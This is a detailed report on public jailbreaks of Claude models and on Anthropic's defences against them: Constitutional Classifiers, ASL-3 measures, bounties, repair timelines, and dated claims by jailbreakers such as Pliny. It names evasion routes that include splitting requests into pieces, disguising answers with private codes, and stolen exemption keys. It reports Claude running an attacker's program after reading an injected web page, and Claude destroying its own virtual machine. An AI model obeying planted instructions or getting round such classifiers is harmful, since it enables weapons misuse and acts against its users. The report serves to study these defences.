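# Public jailbreaks of Claude models, from Claude 3 to Claude 4

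## Claude releases, their safeguards and what counts as a jailbreak

Claude is a family of large language models that answer questions and write text and code. Anthropic, an American company, develops the models and sells access through a chat application and an interface for software developers. It trains them to decline some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Hobbyists write jailbreaks and post the results. Researchers and contractors write them to find a model's weaknesses, either for research or for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission.

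Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical description released with the Claude 3 models, lists jailbreaks, factual errors and bias among the faults of all current language models. It remains unclear how much a given defence slows attackers down and what they get when they succeed. These questions became more pressing in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read a conversation's inputs and outputs and block listed kinds of content.

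### The releases

Claude models come in three sizes: Opus is the largest and most capable, Sonnet is the middle size, and Haiku is the fastest and cheapest. Anthropic announced all three sizes of Claude 3 together, but began the 3.5 generation with Sonnet alone. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model outperformed Claude 3 Opus while running faster and costing less. In October 2024 the company upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its number. Anthropic's papers call the upgrade "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)", but a jailbreak claim about "3.5 Sonnet" can refer to either version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025 (Glover, 2025, *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet Combines Quick Responses and Advanced Reasoning*).

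In the table, ASL stands for AI Safety Level. ASL-2 is Anthropic's baseline set of protections and ASL-3 is a stricter one.

| Model | Release | Safety level | Constitutional Classifiers at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku) | March 2024 | ASL-2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | ASL-2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | ASL-2 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | ASL-2 | No |
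| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3 | Yes, for biological weapons only |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-2 | No |

Models marked "No" in the last column still had other safeguards. Claude 3 already had simpler filters, which flagged prompts that broke Anthropic's usage policy and added an instruction to answer more cautiously. In severe cases, Anthropic blocked the answer. Models before Opus 4 lacked the newer, purpose-built classifiers. In October 2024, a week before the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, Anthropic said its teams were still building real-time classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, describes the upgraded Sonnet then in use as relying solely on harmlessness training. This omits the older filters but correctly implies that the new classifiers were not yet in use.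 Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published a few weeks later, still refers to accelerating the development of targeted classifiers.

Unlike its predecessors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason at length before answering, and Anthropic let users read the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that, anecdotally, seeing the reasoning may help people understand how to jailbreak the model.

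### Refusal training and what a classifier adds

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It comes after the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic writes down a set of principles and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to move the model's answers towards them. Anthropic described part of this process for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It generated prompts that ranged from innocent to harmful, produced several answers to each, scored every answer for refusal, policy violation and usefulness, and then grouped the answers into pairs. If at least one answer in a pair broke the policy, the training data favoured the one that broke it least; otherwise, they favoured the answer that was more helpful and refused less.

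This second rule exists because a model can also fail by declining a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic reports that, compared with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals in its standard mode and 31 per cent fewer when it reasoned at length. The model therefore weighs what a request seems to be for, and a jailbreak exploits this by changing how the request looks.

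Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests with tens of thousands of prompts that openly violated the usage policy. Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43 per cent of them with refusal training alone, but this figure does not measure how it handles disguised requests.

A separate classifier checks the user's messages and Claude's answer as it is being written, and stops the answer if the content falls into a listed category. An attacker who has persuaded Claude to comply must still get both the request and the answer past the classifier, which was trained differently and does only this task.

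### The safety levels

Both levels come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework in which Anthropic ties the strength of its protections to what a model can do. The relevant capability threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses it if it could give substantial help to people with only a basic scientific or technical education who want to make, acquire or use such weapons.

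ASL-2 requires a published usage policy, refusal training, automated detection of misuse, checks on products that let customers retrain a model, and ways for outsiders to report problems, including a bug bounty that pays them for reporting weaknesses. It also requires security defences against opportunistic thieves.

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to show that its measures make it robust to "persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the policy lists seven criteria for this. One requires red-teaming that shows attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Another requires Anthropic to find and fix breaches quickly. ASL-3 also requires much stronger protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run Claude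 without any safeguards.

Anthropic wrote at the launch of Opus 4 that the standard's new deployment measures do not aim to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, non-universal jailbreaks, or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. It added that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a release under ASL-2 only if the model's capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, and the company could not rule out the danger for Opus 4. It judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3. The two models were released on the same day with different protections, so a claim to have broken "Claude 4" means little unless the reader knows which model was attacked.

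According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term ASL could describe a model or its safeguards until October 2024, but has since covered only the safeguards. The 2026 edition drops the idea of fixed lists of controls for future models but retains Anthropic's commitment to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the initial ones.

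### One answer, some answers, nearly all answers

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and wants to keep the recipe for its best cake secret. Making the cake requires answers to ten questions, such as which flour to use, how long to rest the batter and how hot the oven should be. One customer coaxes the oven temperature out of the chatbot. That is a single forbidden answer, and it isn't enough to make the cake. A second customer finds a way of asking that works for only four of the ten questions, which is a real but partial jailbreak. A third finds a strategy that gets a complete answer, with quantities and times, to any of the ten questions. This is a universal jailbreak, and it lets her make the cake even if she has never baked before.

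Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They are worried about non-experts, and each part of the definition reflects something a non-expert would need. The answers must be reliable because a non-expert cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. Most queries must work because the project has many steps, and the answers must be detailed because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure. Uplift, the improvement that a model's help brings over other resources, depends on all three, so a jailbreak that succeeds only by making the model's answers vague or muddled provides little of it.

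The paper uses a toy calculation to show the difference between getting some answers and getting all of them. It treats a scientific process as a chain of steps and assumes that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets partial information. For ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real steps are not. It probably overstates the protection, since an attacker can ask again or fill a gap from a textbook. Still, it shows why detailed answers for six steps out of ten may be much less than six tenths as useful as detailed answers for all ten.

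### Three measures of speed

People who say that a model fell "in hours" or "held for days" may be reading different clocks.

The time from release to the first public claim is the easiest measure to obtain, because it takes only two timestamps. The person who posts chooses the question, the number of tries and the standard of success, so one answer on one topic is enough for a claim. The figure also reflects how much attention a release draws, and it leaves out work done before the release. Someone who spent weeks on a jailbreak for the previous model can post within minutes if it still works on the new one.

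Attacker effort is the total number of working hours, across everyone who tries, that it takes to find a universal jailbreak. To estimate it for a paid contest against an early version of the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed-length time slots, counted the slots in which each participant had used the system, and calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a survey. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reports may push it too high. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the lower end of that interval. The mean is equivalent to about 26 hours for each of the estimated 183 active participants. Any such total counts an expert's hour the same as a beginner's, and it is only a lower bound on the effort needed when nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

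Repair time runs from the discovery of a jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on how serious it judges the threat to be. One of its methods is to train a classifier on many variants of the attack written by a language model. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks but has less effect on dissimilar ones, so a patch can stop the reported jailbreak while a dissimilar one still works. Anthropic has set no such target for fixing jailbreaks that yield material outside the ASL-3 scope, and these may never be fixed.

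A model can be jailbroken on the day of its release and still resist a universal jailbreak for days. Within hours of the release, someone might post a screenshot of Opus 4 giving a forbidden answer unrelated to biological weapons. That would be a real jailbreak, but the classifiers don't cover that topic, so the post would be evidence only about refusal training. Even one answer on biology wouldn't show whether the same strategy works on the next nine questions. Paid testers may need several days to find a universal jailbreak, and a hundred people working ten hours a day put in a thousand hours of effort each day. A tester may also find a universal jailbreak quickly and report it privately, in which case the model still looks unbroken to the public.

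### Checking a public claim

A public jailbreak claim is usually a social media post with a few screenshots and a statement that the model is now jailbroken. Readers often cannot tell which model produced the text, whether the attacker used the chat application or the developer interface, how many attempts failed first, or what the cropped part of the answer contained. A fluent answer may also be wrong, because language models make things up, and a reader without training in the subject may not notice.

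To check a claim of a universal jailbreak, a reader would need the complete prompts and outputs, the number of attempts, a list of questions that somebody other than the attacker had fixed in advance, and a way to grade the answers. Sharma and colleagues based their grading on a helpful-only model, an internal version of the model without refusal training. They collected its answers to the forbidden questions and turned the details that commonly appeared in them into a rubric. An answer's rubric score is the number of those details it contains. In the contest, an answer counted as jailbroken if it reached at least half the score of an average helpful-only answer.

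Outsiders can copy the method but not the baseline, because Anthropic does not offer its helpful-only models to the public. A harder obstacle is that nobody should publish a full set of answers about weapons to prove a claim. The most serious claims are therefore the hardest for the public to check, and readers have to rely on someone who has seen the outputs in private.

One report in the contest at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the classifier had flagged the harmful output, but a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user. They did not count it as a defeat of the classifier. That is fair when judging the classifier, but the distinction would not have mattered to someone trying to get the answers out of the product.

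## How the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 work and what they cover

A classifier has to judge harm from unfinished text if it is to stop an answer while Claude is still writing it. Anthropic trains it to do this using examples that other language models write from a list of rules.

### From a constitution to training data

Anthropic uses the term "constitution" for a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content a classifier should block and the kinds it should let through. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons that prohibits broad activities such as acquiring restricted chemicals and allows subjects such as high-school chemistry. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but are close to the threats it worries about. Its launch report only outlines the Opus 4 constitution.

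The list's permitted categories matter as much as its forbidden ones. The bakery that wants to protect one cake recipe would forbid questions about that cake and allow questions about bread, other cakes and cleaning an oven. A classifier trained only on the forbidden examples might flag any mention of flour. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

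A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, and for each request it writes both harmful and harmless answers. Another language model filters out any refusals. This produces a large set of labelled examples without anyone having to collect real attacks.

Software then varies the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the developer's standing instructions to the model, and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak, sometimes several at once. Each new version keeps the original label because its meaning hasn't changed. The bakery's classifier would learn to recognise the cake recipe in French or in slang.

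The helpful-only model also writes new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones, from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attacks can make the classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each one gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Finally, they collected a pool of harmless text from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

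When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new data, which is much faster than waiting for real examples. But the data may contain only attacks that somebody already knew about or that a model could invent from those, so the classifier may still fail to recognize a new kind of attack.

### Deciding when to stop

Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and learns to block forbidden requests. It also learns to block attempts to set up a private code with the model, because the output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. If a customer and the bakery's chatbot agree to call the oven temperature "the bus number", an answer about a bus number looks innocent by itself.

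After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops sending text. Each training example has a single label for the complete answer, so training compares that label with the estimate after each token and adds up the errors. The sum also includes a term for ordinary next-token prediction, which makes training more stable.

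Because stopping is irreversible, the decision to stop an answer depends on the highest score so far. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the scores for an answer run 0.1, 0.3, 0.85, 0.2. The system stops at the third token, so the low fourth score has no effect. Training directly on the highest score gave better results but could become unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues begin by training on every token's own score and shift gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

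A classifier could judge complete answers accurately but still block them too late, after harmful information has appeared. To check for this, the team took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked one, they cut it off at the point where the classifier would have intervened. A language model then compared the visible text with a helpful-only answer, and judged that it already contained harmful information in 117 cases. This is a small number, though it relies on the language model's judgement.

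### Robustness, over-refusal and computing cost

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that blocked the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on a collection of real multi-turn chatbot conversations.

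The limits on wrongly blocking queries have to be tight because almost all traffic is harmless. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information, and the classifiers wrongly blocked one harmless query in a thousand, they would block about a hundred harmless queries for every real attempt. The first prototype, which was designed with robustness as the priority, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's chat application. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more compute.

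An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide how much more often some users are affected than others. Someone asking for a cover letter will probably never notice the classifiers, while a working chemist or biologist may trigger them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms from their chemical-weapons classifiers rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on overall traffic.

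Robustness also trades off against computation. When the team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks. But a classifier has to read everything that passes through it, and in the team's sample of Claude traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. Enlarging the input classifier therefore adds a lot of computation.

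According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers launched with Opus 4 are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms than the ones outsiders attacked in a public contest earlier that year. Anthropic warns that the launch classifiers might be less robust than the contest results imply.

### The layers around the classifiers

ASL-3 includes several slower measures in addition to the classifiers. They are meant to help Anthropic discover jailbreaks and patch them, though most cannot stop an answer.

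Offline monitoring runs after the conversation, when nobody is waiting for a reply, so Anthropic can use slower and more powerful classifiers, subject to limits on how long it keeps data. Anthropic can use them to find jailbreaks in actual use, measure how often the real-time classifiers fail, and count false alarms.

At launch, Anthropic offered bug bounties of $1,500 to $26,000, with larger sums for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The amount matters because a finder could sell the jailbreak elsewhere. Anthropic said it would look for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and might raise the rewards if so.

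Outside threat intelligence firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks aimed at CBRN weapons, including those from people who would never apply for a bounty. They also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that give software access to Claude, especially keys from organisations whose traffic the classifiers don't check.

Some legitimate research needs material that the classifiers block, so Anthropic can exempt approved organisations from certain classifier actions. It vets each applicant by hand for legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. It can continue to monitor an exempt organisation's use and switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The exemptions spare biologists false alarms, but an attacker with a stolen key could gain access without having to defeat a classifier.

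Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes changes to the exemptions from the classifiers. One large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. A version of Claude for American government networks that carry secret material did not require the classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals rather than to the whole organisation, which should reduce the number of keys that someone could steal to avoid the classifiers.

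The same report says that Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it did not find the results actionable enough. This weakens the defence against an attacker who finds a jailbreak and uses it secretly, because neither the bounty nor a search of public forums will reveal them. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that such an attack was unlikely, because a lone attacker would need to find the jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and public jailbreakers did. That is plausible for a popular target with good rewards. Anthropic has also redacted part of its list of changes, so there may be an undisclosed replacement for the monitoring.

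### Repair as a plan

Anthropic prepared for some jailbreaks to succeed, and much of its case depends on how quickly it can fix the vulnerabilities they expose. It wrote that it could often fix a simpler one within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good the resulting answers are, what the fix costs, and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users.

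Anthropic's quick repair trains a classifier on machine-written variants of an attack. Anthropic tested it with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training the classifier on variants of the older half and testing it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could add days.

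These conditions favour a repair because the prompts all came from the same red-teaming data, so later attacks probably resembled earlier ones more than a stranger's attack would. The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to reduce this problem.

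Anthropic predicted that, with the whole arrangement in place, a publicly known universal jailbreak giving good answers would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If every repair took five days, this would allow one such jailbreak roughly every 25 to 50 days. Anthropic considers a period when its output classifiers fail and let harmful answers through similar to, but worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak.

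Anthropic accepts having such a jailbreak in circulation a tenth of the time because it expects a non-expert trying to build a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasts a few days would be of little use. The company admits that it cannot say with confidence whether somebody might instead get a detailed plan in one short burst and carry it out without further help, in which case a fix ten days later would come too late.

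### What the classifiers cover

The classifiers initially focus exclusively on biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's launch report, which adds that Anthropic was evaluating an expansion to some other CBRN threats. A note to the shorter launch announcement says Anthropic chose this focus because it believed that biological weapons account for "the vast majority of the risk". The announcement itself mostly describes the new protections as directed at CBRN weapons in general.

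TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* described the upgraded safeguards as directed against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This matches the aim of the ASL-3 standard but not what the classifiers covered on the day of release.

Anthropic has said it focused first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. According to its 2026 risk report, a pathogen could cause a pandemic from a single release, whereas an attacker with chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, and the authorities could detect some of them along the way. A chemical attack could still kill many people without matching the worst biological attack, so one can accept this argument and still want a classifier for chemical weapons.

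Even within biology, the classifiers are meant to stop only universal jailbreaks, not partial ones or the release of single well-known facts, though they often block such facts anyway. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance and against approaches to CBRN weapons other than those it studied. Before the launch, it ran the classifiers on two public sets of questions about hazardous biology and virology. They blocked 64.6 per cent of one set and 72.3 per cent of the other, counting a question as blocked if either it or its answer was blocked. They also blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic did not expect full coverage of the public sets, because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions.

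It is possible, perhaps even likely, that the classifiers' scope widened to include chemical weapons during 2025, but the public record does not confirm it. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a date for such a change. Its researchers trained later versions of the classifiers on a constitution they describe as related to CBRN weapons in general, which suggests that Anthropic was at least testing a wider scope by the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic described the ASL-3 deployment standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons. In its February 2026 report, however, Anthropic still gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, says only that it will continue to examine chemical ones, and lists a bug bounty with eight questions, all of them biological. The outside firms search for both chemical and biological jailbreaks, but their searches do not block anything.

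### Three requests, two models

The table shows which safeguards in place at launch could stop an answer from reaching three hypothetical users, each with a jailbreak that sometimes defeats refusal training. One wants help with a cybercrime, one with a chemical weapon and one with a biological weapon. Each tries both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

| Request | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
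| Cybercrime | Refusal training and general misuse detection | Refusal training and general misuse detection |
| Chemical weapon | Refusal training and general misuse detection | Refusal training and general misuse detection |
| Biological weapon | Input classifier, refusal training, output classifier and general misuse detection | Refusal training and general misuse detection |

"General misuse detection" is the automated detection that ASL-2 requires for every model. The standard does not require this detection to stop an answer in progress, so in some cases it may only lead to action against the account afterwards.

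The cybercrime request gets past the Opus 4 classifiers because Anthropic designed them to allow it. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published lists hacking and phishing scams as permitted. Both are harmful, but training the classifier to ignore them keeps it focused on chemical weapons. The biological constitution may well follow the same pattern.

Requests about chemical weapons fall within the threats that ASL-3 is supposed to address, but no Constitutional Classifier on Opus 4 covered them at launch. If somebody published a jailbreak for these requests, the firms that search for CBRN jailbreaks might notice it. Anthropic could then retrain the model or extend the classifiers, but it had no chemical classifier to patch. Outside testers later reported getting chemical-weapons material out of the model.

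For the biological request to succeed on Opus 4, the prompt has to look harmless to the input classifier and still persuade Claude to comply. The answer then has to stay below the output classifier's threshold from the first token to the last while being detailed enough to be useful. If a jailbreak meets all these conditions, the remaining safeguards are the bounty, the monitoring and the repair plan.

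The same person could switch to Sonnet 4, which is protected only by refusal training and the general detection. Anthropic accepts this because it considers Sonnet 4 less useful for the purpose. In a controlled trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, people with an unguarded Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and people with an unguarded Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5 and Sonnet 4 by 1.7, both below the threshold of 2.8 for requiring ASL-3. The margins of error are wide, at 11 to 13 percentage points. Sonnet 4 still appears to have helped, so the decision to leave it without classifiers depends on how much help Anthropic will tolerate.

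### The 2026 redesign

Further testing exposed a weakness in reading prompts and answers separately. Some attacks broke a request into harmless-looking pieces that the model put back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without the prompt, as with the bus number in the bakery example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a new design in response. It came from a team at Anthropic that included several people who had co-written the original paper.

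The team's first change was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It needed no special training; the team kept an existing input classifier running as the answer arrived. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as in the older design, but computation rose by half because a larger model now had to process the answers too.

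To reduce compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check that the user never sees. It is about a third of the size of the second model and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so the two stages use about 0.33 and 0.10 of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. The full system uses less than a fifth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Only part of that saving comes from the cascade, because the second-stage model is also newer and more efficient, which by itself reduces compute threefold.

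The last change replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In the paper's example, which uses an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

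A probe that checks every token can easily raise false alarms, so the team made two changes to its training. The first averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged. The second changes how much each error counts. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50 per cent. The new method gives almost no weight to points where the probe's score for harm is low, and a great deal to points where it is high. The probe can then keep its score low until something harmful appears, and training penalises it heavily for confidently flagging harmless text.

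In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It also reads the activations of one model, so a new Claude model presumably needs a new probe.

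The team compared four designs, with the cost of the older one set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The figures for the last design come from a month-long shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. A shadow deployment normally means that a system evaluates live traffic without acting on the results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the design would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed for Opus 4's traffic.

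That account also presents the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent fall, which is measured against the 0.38 per cent in the original paper. The fall is about a third when measured against the team's later build of the older design, which refused 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, which would include any real attacks. The reduction in computation is more impressive, and it did not visibly weaken the defence, since red-teamers found no universal jailbreak of the final design in about 1,700 hours.

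## Public claims by individual jailbreakers after each release

Independent jailbreakers are often the first to announce a successful attack on a new Claude model. They seldom count their hours or failed attempts, which Anthropic can do for the red-teamers it pays. But their posts are dated, so readers can check whether the time from release to the first claimed jailbreak grew after Anthropic added classifiers.

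### Pliny the Liberator

Many of the claims come from one person, who posts on X as Pliny the Liberator. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him, under the name Pliny the Prompter, after he jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model at about 10.30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted his jailbreak about four hours later, at 2.29 pm. None of the Claude claims has such exact times for both the release and the jailbreak.

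Pliny said that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that he hopes to show developers that guardrails and content filters are mostly futile. He earned money from contract work, including red-teaming, so he had much more reason to publicise his successes than his failures. He also argued that responsible red-teaming finds weaknesses before they get out of hand. That is plausible, but anyone can copy a prompt he posts until the developer addresses it.

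The interview is less reliable on dates. Pliny said he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, which would be the late summer of 2023, but according to the article he founded an online community of jailbreakers in May 2023. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to trust a post's timestamp over later recollection.

A year before Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers, Pliny considered separate filters a bigger obstacle than refusal training. He said the hardest systems to jailbreak were those that restrict the input, for example to voice, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation. This is one attacker's impression, but he had no reason to exaggerate how well filters work.

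He also said that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could usually get it working again by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. If so, his prompts kept working over time, though not on every attempt.

### From Claude 3 to Claude 3.7

Pliny told VentureBeat that Claude 3 Haiku was among the easiest models to break, and that his favourite jailbreak was the one for Claude 3 Opus, partly because of "how universal that jailbreak is". He seems to have meant that it worked on many kinds of request, which is a looser sense than the one Anthropic's researchers use. The interview took place at least two months after the March release, so it doesn't show how soon Pliny succeeded. VentureBeat lists drug recipes among the outputs he got from various models, but doesn't say which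 outputs came from Claude. Pliny said that AI companies had contacted him and been impressed, but he didn't say whether Anthropic was one of them.

The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) covered the release on 20 June. On 29 June, Thacker's *Unleashing Claude 3.5 Sonnet As A Hacker* (2024) described using a jailbreak that Pliny had shared on X. Thacker wanted the model to suggest ways of attacking software, which Anthropic trains it to decline, and he reported that Pliny's prompt got past the refusals. If he is right, the model was jailbroken within nine days of its release, and Pliny may have done it much sooner. This is also the closest any of these claims comes to being replicated, since a second person used the prompt and said it worked. However, Thacker was looking for a useful tool, and he may have been satisfied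 with a prompt that failed fairly often.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects other people's reactions to each new model, including jailbreaks. His *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) records no jailbreak of the new model. It includes a complaint from a user, Zack Davis, that 3.5 Sonnet no longer complied when he told it that its refusal was itself offensive, a tactic that had worked well on Claude 3 Opus. Within nine days, somebody was using a different method that worked on 3.5 Sonnet.

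The regular jailbreak section in Zvi's next weekly round-up, *AI #70* (2024), also lists no claim against 3.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence that nobody had made one, because Zvi picks what interests him. The section's only item is a paper about splitting a harmful task between two models. A weaker model without safeguards does the openly harmful parts, and a stronger one does the difficult parts that look innocent. According to the paper, this raised the success rate on malicious tasks from under 3 per cent to 43 per cent. The stronger model never has to give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent, so it is doubtful that this counts as jailbreaking it. Zvi thought the safeguards were still useful if they forced attackers to go to this trouble.

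Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) also announced a test version of a feature that lets the model operate a computer. Zvi's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024) mentions Pliny's "inevitable jailbreak explorations" and an odd exchange he had with the model during them. A commenter on Zvi's newsletter reported seeing that Pliny had already got Claude to destroy the virtual machine it was running on. The report is second-hand, and it isn't clear that Claude's safeguards were meant to prevent this, since people can have good reasons to delete a test machine.

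On 25 October, three days after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, who had put an instruction on a web page and let Claude visit it. As Willison (2024) describes it, Claude downloaded and ran a program that connected the computer to an attacker's control server. This is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that the model will read so that it acts against its user. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. A timeline that counts both will make the safeguards against misuse look weaker than they are.

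For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this report has no claimant, time from release or content for a jailbreak claim. That does not show that the model was hard to jailbreak, because it had no Constitutional Classifiers and its predecessor, with much the same kinds of protection, had lasted nine days at most. Dating a claim is also difficult because Anthropic ran a public demo of its classifiers in February 2025, the month of the model's release, so a post from that month saying somebody had broken "Claude" may refer to the demo.

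### Opus 4 on its first day

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In *Claude 4 You* (2025), Zvi wrote that if Pliny wanted to jailbreak a system with ASL-3 protections, he would. Zvi then corrected himself, saying this had already happened on day one, "at least for the basic stuff". He wasn't surprised, because he understood that ASL-3 was meant to make jailbreaks harder to achieve and easier to detect. He also thanked Pliny for publishing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own application.

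In a comment on the copy of *Claude 4 You* on the discussion forum LessWrong, a writer who says "we" and appears to work at Anthropic explained that Pliny's attack and one by the research organisation FAR.AI both concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic was applying its strongest protections only to biological weapons, so neither attack was in scope.

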